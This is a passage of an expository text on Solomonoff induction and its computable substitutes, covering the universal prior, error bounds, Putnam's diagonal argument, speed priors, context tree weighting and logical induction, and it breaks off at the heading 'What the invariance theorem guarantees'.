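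The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 in a loop. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than the sequence itself. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

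Andrei Kolmogorov published the idea in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969, both independently of Solomonoff. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff had introduced it before either of them, but only to help construct a prior.

### From random bits to a prior

Suppose someone chooses the input to a universal machine by tossing a coin, entering 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most inputs chosen this way are nonsense, but some begin with a working program. The input begins with a particular 10-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the probability.

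To predict a sequence that keeps growing, the theory uses a *monotone* machine, which reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and can't erase anything it has written. The *universal prior* of a string $x$ is the probability that the output of such a machine $U$ starts with $x$ when the input is random:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The sum includes a program only if it would not have produced $x$ without its last bit. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds this condition to prevent double counting. If the input 0110 is enough to produce $x$, then 01100 and 01101 produce it too, but the probability of 1/16 for 0110 already includes both. Without the condition, the sum could be infinite, because the $2^n$ strings of $n$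 bits each have a weight of $2^{-n}$, so every length could add as much as 1.

If a 30-bit program prints 1s forever, the universal prior assigns a string of a hundred 1s a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Under a fair coin, the string's probability is $2^{-100}$, which is smaller by a factor of at least $2^{70}$.

The predicted probability that the next bit is $a$, after the string $x$, is a ratio:

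$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with programs as the hypotheses. A program either produces the observed string or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then deletes every program whose output disagrees with the data, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

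The real sum has infinitely many terms, but an example with three shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only three programs are consistent with some string $x$, and that each writes its next bit without reading more input.

| Length of program | Prior weight | Posterior probability | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 = 32/1,024 | 32/37 ≈ 0.865 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 = 4/1,024 | 4/37 ≈ 0.108 | 1 |
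| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1/37 ≈ 0.027 | 0 |

The three weights add up to 37/1,024, which is $M(x)$. Only the 8-bit program predicts a 1, so $M(x1)$ is 4/1,024 and the probability of a 1 is 4/37, or about 11%. If a 1 appears, only the 8-bit program remains. If a 0 appears, that program drops out and the 5-bit program's posterior probability rises to 32/33.

Longer programs can together match or outweigh the shortest one if enough of them make the same prediction. Eight different 8-bit programs that all predicted a 1 would together weigh as much as the single 5-bit program. Hutter and colleagues connect this averaging with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest.

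### An average over probability rules

Each program in the toy case produces one definite sequence, but the theory also covers chance processes, because a program can read the random bits that follow its instructions. Suppose that a certain 20 bits of input make the machine read two further bits at a time, writing 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. On random input, the machine then behaves like a coin that gives a 1 three-quarters of the time. The input starts with those 20 instruction bits with probability $2^{-20}$, so the universal prior gives this biased coin a weight of at least $2^{-20}$.

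The same reasoning works for every machine that a universal machine can imitate. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that the $i$-th machine's output starts with $x$ when its input is random, and let $\ell_i$ be the length of the code that makes $U$ imitate it. Then

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x)$$

This is again a Bayesian average, over an enormous list of probability rules. The two definitions describe the same priors. Sterkenburg reports that every universal machine corresponds to some computable set of weights on the list, and vice versa.

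Many of the rules on the list are defective, because a machine can write part of a sequence and then calculate forever without writing more. Suppose the toy case also includes a program of this kind, with a length of 7 bits and a weight of 8/1,024. It has produced $x$, so it raises $M(x)$ to 45/1,024, but it will never produce $x0$ or $x1$. The probability of a 1 is now 4/45 and that of a 0 is 33/45, and the remaining 8/45 is the share of the program that writes nothing after $x$.

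A *semimeasure* is a prediction rule whose probabilities for the possible next bits may add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalises these probabilities by dividing each by their sum, which in the toy case brings the probability of a 1 back to 4/37. Some researchers have suggested instead treating the gap as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg objects that if the sequence might end, one could encode that possibility within the sequence and predict it like anything else.

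No general method can distinguish a program that has stopped writing from one that is just slow, so the defective programs can't be deleted beforehand. The list therefore includes every rule that is *semi-computable*, meaning that a computer can approach its probabilities from below. For $M$, the computer runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to the total when its output reaches $x$. The total rises toward $M(x)$, but the computer can never determine how far it still has to rise.

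Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, worked out this framework in 1970 and 1971. In the abstract of his 1964 paper, Solomonoff had acknowledged that he had few rigorous results and wasn't certain that all four of his proposed models were equivalent. Levin proved that $M$ is the largest semi-computable semimeasure, up to a constant factor. For any other such semimeasure $\nu$, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $M(x) \ge c\,\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. The constant can be about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$.

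Hutter and colleagues also describe a universal prior for finished objects, $m(x)$, which is the probability that a machine with random input prints exactly $x$ and then stops. Levin showed in 1974 that $m(x)$ equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. The shortest program for an object therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of its prior probability, no matter how many longer programs also print it.

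### A bound on the total error

In 1978, Solomonoff published a theorem on how quickly these predictions improve. Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the data. It may involve chance, but a program of $K(\mu)$ bits must be able to calculate its probabilities. Write $x_{<t}$ for all the bits before the $t$-th. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

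The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over an infinite series of predictions, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might generate. The right side is a fixed number, so the total expected squared error is finite.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian average loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than a hypothesis of weight $w$. The weight of $\mu$ in the universal prior is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. The factor $\ln 2$, or 0.693, converts this from bits to natural logarithms. Now take the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. The expected extra loss on each prediction is

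$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{M(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

This quantity, the *relative entropy*, is at least the sum of the squared gaps. For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 and $M$ predicts 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.0216. The squared gaps are 0.01 each for the 1 and the 0, for a total of 0.02. Since the extra losses total at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, the squared gaps do too.

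The constant in the bound varies between papers. Hutter and colleagues give the bound as half of $K(\mu)\ln 2$ because they count only the error in the probability of a 0, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues count the errors for both symbols. If the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, the two errors are the same size, so counting both doubles the total. Péter Gács proved a version of the theorem for the unnormalised $M$, but Solomonoff notes that the constant can be much smaller for the normalised one. Marcus Hutter later extended the theorem from bits to any finite alphabet, which would include the tokens of a language model.

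If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693. A prediction that is wrong by 10 percentage points counts for 0.02 toward this bound, so with normalised predictions, the expected number of errors of at least that size is at most about 34,700. For errors of at least 50 percentage points, the limit is about 1,390.

Grau-Moya and colleagues write that if the source is a deterministic program of $N$ bits, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than $N$ wrong predictions and then predicts everything correctly. However, a user can't recognise the last mistake when it happens, and normally wouldn't know $N$.

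The bound limits the sum of the errors but does not determine when they occur. For example, a source might print a trillion 1s and then switch to the binary digits of π. Its program is short, so the bound is small, yet $M$ will assign a very high probability to another 1 at the moment of the switch. One serious error among a trillion good predictions adds little to the total, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any single answer, even after a long run of successes.

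*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* reports that such lapses never quite stop, because $M$ can still predict poorly at times with a simple description. Suppose a source prints 1s forever. A program that prints a 0 at the millionth position needs only a few more bits than one that never does, because "one million" has a short description. Placing the 0 at position 738,201 takes more bits. $M$ therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 at the millionth position than at position 738,201.

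Convergence to the true probabilities also has exceptions in principle, because it occurs only with probability 1 under $\mu$. Hutter and Muchnik's *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* treats convergence on every individual random sequence as a separate and stronger claim.

### A question as a string to continue

Any text is a string of bits once a computer has stored it, so a question can go at the end of a string and $M$ can assign probabilities to the continuations. In his 2003 paper, Solomonoff took a more direct route. He imagined a set of earlier questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ with their answers $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and used as hypotheses all the computable rules $O_j$ that give probabilities to answers when they receive a question. The prediction for a new question is proportional to

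$$\sum_j 2^{-\ell(O_j)} \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} O_j(A_i \mid Q_i)\right] O_j(A_{n+1} \mid Q_{n+1})$$

A rule gets more weight if it is short and if it gave the earlier answers a high probability. The convergence theorem also applies here. If a rule of $k$ bits generates the answers, the total expected squared error over every symbol of every answer is less than $k \ln 2$.

Solomonoff himself raised an objection. Suppose the system has answered many algebra questions and now rarely makes mistakes. If the next question is about linguistics, nobody would expect it to stay as accurate. His answer is that a rule that covers both subjects needs a much longer description than one for algebra alone, so $k$ increases and the theorem allows new errors. The theorem still holds, but a good record on familiar questions is no evidence of accuracy on an unfamiliar one.

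When Solomonoff induction is given the training text followed by a question about an obscure clergyman's birth year, its confidence in each possible year depends on how many bits a program needs to specify that year. If the text only narrows the year down to 64 possibilities, a program needs about 6 bits to specify any one of them, so each gets a probability of roughly $2^{-6}$, or 1.6%. This low, even spread is appropriate when the text gives so little information about the year, although a round year such as 1850 may get slightly more probability than the others.

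Suppose the text also contains an almanac that gives the year as 1848. Some programs copy dates from the almanac when a question asks for them, while others choose a year independently. Whenever an answer elsewhere in the text matches the almanac, the copying programs don't need to specify it separately. If this makes them 5 bits shorter overall, they have 32 times the weight of the others, and the probability of 1848 rises to about 97%.

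That 97% is the probability that "1848" comes next in the string. It is also the probability that the answer is correct only if the string contains correct answers. Even a perfect predictor will repeat a popular error if the text does. Someone who wants the probability that an answer is true has to supply examples whose answers careful people have checked. The theorem then applies to the rule that generates checked answers, and $k$ is the length of that rule.

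Questions of pure calculation cause no special difficulty for Solomonoff induction. A short program can test whether a number is prime, so after enough examples of such questions with correct answers, programs that perform the test have most of the weight in the average. Solomonoff induction then assigns a probability close to 1 to $2^{61}-1$ being prime, because the theory puts no limit on how long a program may run.

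### The case that this solves induction

David Hume posed the problem of induction in the eighteenth century, when he argued that no amount of past experience can prove that the future will be similar. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) claims that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework with a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of hypotheses and prior. "Unique" is an overstatement, since each universal machine has its own version of the prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved" Hume's problem.

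Another advantage of the universal prior, according to Hutter, is that it gives general laws a probability above zero, which most of the usual continuous priors don't. By Laplace's formula, someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias who has seen a thousand heads and no tails gives the next toss a 99.9% chance of landing heads. But she gives only a 50% chance to another thousand heads in a row, and no chance to the law that this coin always lands heads, because a bias of exactly 1 starts with a probability of zero. If heads are written as 1s, the universal prior gives a positive weight to the program that prints 1s forever. As the 1s continue, they rule out the programs that would have printed a 0 by then, and the posterior probability that the sequence will consist of 1s forever approaches 1.

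Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi count it as another sign of the idea's importance that three very different definitions of the prior for finished objects agree up to constant factors. The prior can be defined as the largest semi-computable semimeasure, as the output distribution of a machine with random input, or as the distribution that gives an object $x$ a probability of $2^{-K(x)}$. This agreement shows that the mathematics is natural, but it is weaker evidence that the world favours short programs.

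Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the guarantee of convergence, which requires only that every hypothesis on the list has some positive weight. He seems right about convergence, though the weights do affect how large the total error can be. But no prior can give every hypothesis a large weight, because the weights add up to at most 1. For example, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight above one in a thousand.

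A more basic objection is that the convergence theorem assumes a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute. The theorem does not apply if this assumption is false, and Hume could fairly ask what justifies the assumption.

The best reply to Hume is to compare $M$ with other predictors without claiming anything about the source. The bound of $-\log_2 w$ holds for any source, so the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length in bits of that predictor's program. This doesn't prove that the future will resemble the past, but it means that $M$ predicts a sequence well if some computer program can. The reply's weakness is that $M$ is not computable, so nobody can use it as a method.

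## Why the ideal cannot be computed

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer program can produce. He was attacking the work of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that a machine following the right formula would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and his proof rules out such a machine. Sterkenburg (2018) sets out the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* and asks whether Solomonoff induction escapes it.

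### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A predictor is a program that reads a string of bits and computes the probability that the next bit is 1. For any predictor, we can write a second program, a *spoiler*, that builds a string by going against the predictions. The spoiler runs the predictor on the string so far, adds a 0 if the probability of a 1 is above 50% and a 1 otherwise, and then repeats the process.

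Laplace's formula makes an easy victim. After $k$ ones in $n$ bits, it gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

| Bits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Bit the spoiler writes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The spoiler outputs 10101 and so on forever. This pattern is easy to continue, but the formula never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

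The same construction works against any computable predictor. If the predictor can only approximate its probabilities, the spoiler calculates them closely enough to find a bit with a probability below 0.51, and writes that bit. The spoiler's sequence is also computable, because the spoiler is the predictor plus a few lines of code. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. A programmer could add that sequence to the predictor's hypotheses, but the same construction would then work against the modified predictor.

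Shane Legg also concluded in 2006 that no short program can predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. If a predictor's program has $k$ bits, the spoiler's program is only slightly longer. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore have a program of roughly $n$ bits or more itself.

Putnam's example was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam seems to have the stronger argument, since a person who saw red at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 would soon notice the pattern.

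Putnam also thought that scientists had a method that avoids the problem. They propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that the hypotheses come from outside the method, and that Carnap could take hypotheses from outside too. Sterkenburg agrees. A Bayesian average also learns any computable sequence once somebody adds it to the list of hypotheses, and Putnam's proof shows only that no program can list them all.

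### Computing from below, and computing in the limit

A program can write out all programs in order of length, but no program can select the ones that always give a prediction. If one could, it could also average their predictions, and the average would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, which cannot exist.

Solomonoff and Levin avoid this problem by keeping the programs that get stuck. Their wider class consists of the semi-computable semimeasures and includes the universal prior $M$, which is itself an average over the class.

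Estimates of a semi-computable quantity never fall, so each one is a guaranteed minimum. A quantity is *limit-computable* if a computer can produce estimates that approach it, even if they sometimes rise and sometimes fall. None of these estimates is a guaranteed bound, and no general method can determine how far an estimate is from the true value.

The prior probability $M(x)$ is semi-computable, but a prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise as the computation goes on, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. In the toy case with programs of 5, 8 and 10 bits, only the 8-bit program predicts a 1. If it is the first to produce $x$, the estimated probability of a 1 is 100%. When the 10-bit program finishes, the estimate drops to 4/5, and when the 5-bit program finishes, it drops to 4/37, or 11%. If a slow 6-bit program that also predicts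 a 1 finishes a year later, the estimate rises to 20/53, or 38%.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that the predictions of $M$ are not semi-computable. They used a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, but $M$ keeps failing to become nearly certain of the repetition. If $M$'s predictions were semi-computable, they could be used to build a semi-computable rule that always predicts the repetition. $M$ would have to match that rule to within a constant factor, and on this sequence it doesn't.

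Sterkenburg found a shorter proof that goes back to Putnam. Suppose the predictions were semi-computable, so that each could be approximated by estimates that only rise. Let a program write a run of 1s. $M$ learns any computable sequence, including endless 1s, so at some point it must give another 1 a probability above 0.5. The program could detect this, because the rising estimate would eventually pass 0.5. It would then write a 0, start a new run of 1s until the same thing happened, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so $M$ should learn it. Yet $M$ would favour a 1 immediately before each of the infinitely many 0s. This contradiction shows that the predictions can't be semi-computable. In reality, the program never gets a reliable signal, because an estimate above 0.5 may later fall back below it.

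Counting only programs with endless output makes the prior even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines, this restricted prior isn't limit-computable. They argue that an ideal should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it.

Admitting every limit-computable predictor to the class would not help either. A computer with an *oracle*, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will halt, could calculate any limit-computable prediction. A spoiler with the same oracle could therefore defeat each of these predictors in the original way. Sterkenburg notes that the argument repeats for every stronger oracle in the usual hierarchy.

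### Answering before the limit

Someone who wants Solomonoff's probability that the clergyman was born in 1848 can run programs until she needs an answer, then use the latest ratio. Leike and Hutter describe this as an anytime algorithm, one that gives a preliminary answer whenever the user stops it. The answer is close to the right one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but she has no way to know whether it has. An estimate that has stayed at 97% for a week is no more reliable, because a short program that has been running all week may still finish and outweigh all the others.

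Sterkenburg points out that someone using an approximation also has to decide when to stop computing. If they follow a rule that a computer could carry out, such as a time limit, then the approximation and the rule together are a computable predictor, and a sequence can be constructed that defeats it. If no computer could reproduce their decisions, they are relying on an ability that the method was supposed to replace. The choice of approximation matters too, because two approximations may never come to agree. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) bases a separate objection on this fact.

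### Limits on length, time and output

The most direct substitute for $M$ limits the length of each program, the number of steps it may run and the length of its output. Grau-Moya and colleagues use such a substitute when they train networks on the output of random programs. A 20-bit limit on program length leaves about two million programs to run, and a 40-bit limit leaves about two trillion.

The result is still a Bayesian average. If a 30-bit program produces the whole sequence within the limits, the average's total log loss is at most 30 bits. A program that exceeds the step limit by even one step gets no weight, however well it would have predicted.

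The question of whether $2^{61}-1$ is prime shows the effect. A very short program can test a number by trying every possible divisor, but this number requires about 760 million odd divisors, so the program can't finish within a limit of a million steps. The average then depends on faster programs, including some that use the frequency of primes to give a probability near 5%.

As the limits rise, the bounded average approaches $M$, but nobody can calculate how high they have to be for a given accuracy. Sterkenburg doubts that calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction means much, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of universal machine and limits. He also notes that no approximation learns every computable sequence, which is the property that made $M$ attractive. He is right about both, but a bounded average still has an advantage over an arbitrary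 predictor, because anyone can list the programs that it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as.

### The speed prior

A strict time limit treats a program that takes 999,999 steps as acceptable and one that takes 1,000,001 as worthless. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gradual penalty in 2002, which he named the *speed prior*. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it together with a variant of their own that has a simpler formula:

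$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that the program $p$ takes to produce $x$. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program's length. Schmidhuber's original version penalises length more heavily, with a weight in effect proportional to $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$.

The formula above can give a faster program more weight than a shorter one. Édouard Lucas and Derrick Lehmer developed a test for whether numbers of the form $2^p-1$ are prime, which takes 59 squarings for $2^{61}-1$. Suppose that trial division takes a program of 100 bits and $2^{30}$ steps, while the Lucas–Lehmer test takes 110 bits and $2^{12}$ steps. The universal prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the longer one. The formula above gives them weights of $2^{-130}$ and $2^{-122}$, so the longer program gets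 256 times as much weight as the shorter one.

The speed prior is computable because its estimates have a known margin of error. Once a computer has found every program that produces $x$ within $T$ steps, each remaining program has its weight divided by more than $T$. Together, the remaining programs can therefore add at most $1/T$ to $S(x)$, whereas slow programs can add more than that to an estimate of $M$.

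A useful prediction needs a margin well below $S(x)$ itself, however, and $S(x)$ can be tiny. For a string of $n$ bits with no pattern it is around $2^{-n}$, so $T$ has to be around $2^n$. The computer then has to consider every input that a program could read in $2^n$ steps, and their number grows as 2 to the power of $2^n$. Filan and colleagues prove that their prior is computable within this kind of doubly exponential time, but that no polynomial-time program can compute it. (An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.)

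They also prove that the variant learns to predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, including sources that involve chance. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove this only for sources without chance. Both priors lose Solomonoff induction's guarantee for patterns that take very long to compute. Schmidhuber defended the preference for speed as a guess that whatever process generates our observations has limited resources. This assumption is stronger than computability and just as hard to test.

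### Context tree weighting

*Context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, excludes far more hypotheses so that it can calculate its average exactly. Each hypothesis is a rule in which the next bit depends on a few of the bits just before it, and the number of bits can vary. For example, under one rule the next bit might be 1 with probability 0.9 after a 0, but after a 1 the probability might also depend on the bit before that 1.

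With at most six bits of context there are about 210 billion ways to arrange such a rule. The algorithm doesn't go through them one at a time. For each context $s$, it calculates

$$P_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P^{\text{coin}}_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}$$

The term $P^{\text{coin}}_s$ is the probability of all the bits that followed $s$ if they came from a single coin of unknown bias. The other term covers the possibility that the bit before $s$ matters, in which case the algorithm splits the data into the contexts $0s$ and $1s$ and treats each the same way. At the maximum depth, $P_s$ is the coin term alone. A new bit changes the values for only seven contexts, those of length zero to six, so each update takes little computation.

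This method predicts the alternating sequence well, although Laplace's formula could not. Suppose the maximum depth is one and the bits 1010101010 follow an initial 0. For the coin terms, the method uses a variant of Laplace's formula, $(k+\frac{1}{2})/(n+1)$. The ten bits have a probability of about 0.00024 under the single-coin rule and about 0.061 under the rule that each bit depends on the one before it. The second rule therefore gets 99.6% of the posterior weight, and the average gives a 91.5% probability that the next bit is 1, compared with 50% under Laplace's formula.

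Context tree weighting keeps the exact Bayesian calculation and the bound on log loss, but it can learn only laws of finite span, in Carnap's sense. It could never learn that a sequence consists of the binary digits of π, or that the 1s are at the prime positions. Still, for many practical sequences, a good average over modest rules is more useful than an average over all rules that is too slow to be practical. Joel Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting in 2011 as the predictor in a program that learned simple games, including a small version of Pac-Man.

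### Certainty about arithmetic

The bounded universal prior gave $2^{61}-1$ a sensible probability of being prime only because someone had set a time limit of a million steps. Probability theory allows no such uncertainty. If $A$ implies $B$, $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

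In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a distant digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets she is sure to lose. Someone who gives $2^{61}-1$ a 5% chance of being prime should be willing to sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The number is prime, so she is certain to lose 95 cents. But only a buyer who has done the calculation can know that the ticket is a bargain, and she may never meet such a buyer.

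The obstacle for a single number is the time needed to finish a calculation, but no amount of time is enough for arithmetic as a whole. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function can obey the laws of probability and also give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic to any precision, with the axioms given probability 1. It could then go through the sentences in order, each time accepting either the sentence or its negation, so long as everything accepted so far has a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two choices always passes this test, and the program can recognise it by calculating to enough decimal places. The program would thus decide every sentence of arithmetic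 without contradicting the axioms or itself. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

Mercier and colleagues show that no semi-computable function meets the requirements either, but some limit-computable functions do. They consider these functions useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results about unlimited data, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Nobody knows how fast the approximations to these limit-computable functions improve. If the function must give probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers, including truths that the axioms can't prove, no formula of arithmetic can define it.

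One response is to require less of the reasoner. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that she may be unsure whether $A$ implies $B$, as long as she accepts $B$ once she has learned both $A$ and the implication. Mercier and colleagues recommend exploring requirements of this kind. These requirements allow for ignorance about logic, but they don't determine whether a claim about a number that nobody has tested should get a probability of 5% or 50%.

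### A market in sentences

In the usual theory, a reasoner's probabilities must not let anyone make a certain profit by betting against them. *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016, requires only that nobody with limited computing power could make an unlimited profit from such bets.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in sentences of arithmetic that opens every day. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the sentence's probability. A slow process proves and publishes more theorems each day. A *trader* is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell based on the prices. It must produce its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$.

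Many sentences stay unproven for a long time, so the definition of profit has to allow for shares whose value nobody knows yet. On each day, a trader's holdings have a value for each way of marking the sentences true or false that the proofs so far have not ruled out by simple logic. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit, which means it risks a limited sum and can gain an unlimited one. Prices that no efficient trader can exploit form a *logical inductor*.

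Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm introduces the traders one after another and gives each a budget. The budgets shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, like the weights in a prior. The algorithm then combines the traders into one and searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Such prices always exist because traders must react gradually to price changes. Suppose the large trader buys a share at a price of $0 and sells at $1. Since its demand changes smoothly, it does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. The same rule also deals with a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents", which would be false at a high price and true at a low one. The market sets its price extremely close to 50 cents, and no gradual strategy can gain much from the difference.

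### What the prices guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from the ban on exploitation. Every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. This doesn't contradict the proof by Mercier and colleagues, because the limiting prices are only limit-computable. The prices on any particular day are computable, but they may violate the laws of probability.

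The market can also assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program writes out an endless series of theorems, each much harder to prove than the one before. If the market kept pricing them at 60 cents, a trader could buy each one as it appeared and make unlimited profit. Prices on the new theorems must therefore approach one dollar, even if the proofs arrive many years later.

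When traders can find no usable pattern in a series of sentences, the prices approach the fraction of those sentences that are true. Suppose each sentence claims that a particular digit of π is a 7, and each digit is too far out for any trader to calculate in time. If the traders can find no pattern in these digits, the prices of successive claims approach 10 cents.

Calibration follows from similar reasoning. Suppose sentences priced near 70 cents kept turning out true 80% of the time. A trader could buy every sentence at that price and make an average of about 10 cents on each. If the trader learns whether each sentence is true before betting on the next, the average gap between prices and outcomes must shrink to zero. When answers arrive late, the guarantee is weaker because the trader runs out of money while waiting. The share of true sentences might then keep drifting away from 70%,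 but it must keep coming back, and if it ever settles, it must do so near 70%.

When the sentences describe a sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing, the limiting prices give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's $M$ gives it.

### Why it remains a theory

If no polynomial-time trader can exploit a market, then no polynomial-time program can compute its prices, for the reason Putnam discovered. If such a program existed, a trader could run it on the earlier sentences that refer to their own price, one for each day, and learn in advance whether each is true. The trader could then buy the sentence when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time. It would never have to risk more than a dollar, since it could wait for one sentence to be proven or refuted before betting on another.

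The published algorithm finds the prices by brute-force search, which makes it far slower than this argument requires. With 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about $10^{100}$ combinations.

A more serious weakness is that the results concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, leaves it a logical inductor. It could give every sentence the same price for the first billion days. The theory therefore offers no guarantee to a user who needs to know today how likely it is that a particular number is prime. Solomonoff's theorem also guarantees little about a single answer, but it does limit the predictor's total error by an amount that depends on the length of a program.

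*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies the idea to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices, for which efficient programs recommend options and predict the reward. The agent has to test each program repeatedly and follow those whose recommendations deliver the predicted reward. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff. The guarantee again holds only in the long run.

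In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu aim instead to formalize a way mathematicians often estimate quantities. The mathematician treats a quantity's parts as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, then corrects the estimate. The 5% estimate that $2^{61}-1$ is prime uses only the number's size and the fact that it is odd. But any prime factor of it must be one more than a multiple of 122, which rules out every prime below 367. A formula that Samuel Wagstaff proposed in 1983 accounts for facts like these and raises the estimate to about 25%. Each step is an argument that anyone can check, and none requires a long record of past bets. The paper lists properties that an algorithm for such estimates should have, and leaves open whether any algorithm has them.

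## Which prior counts as simple

Every guarantee of Solomonoff induction depends on the length of a program, which varies with the choice of universal machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, and nothing in the mathematics singles one out. Two people who follow Solomonoff's method can therefore start from different priors and give different answers.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

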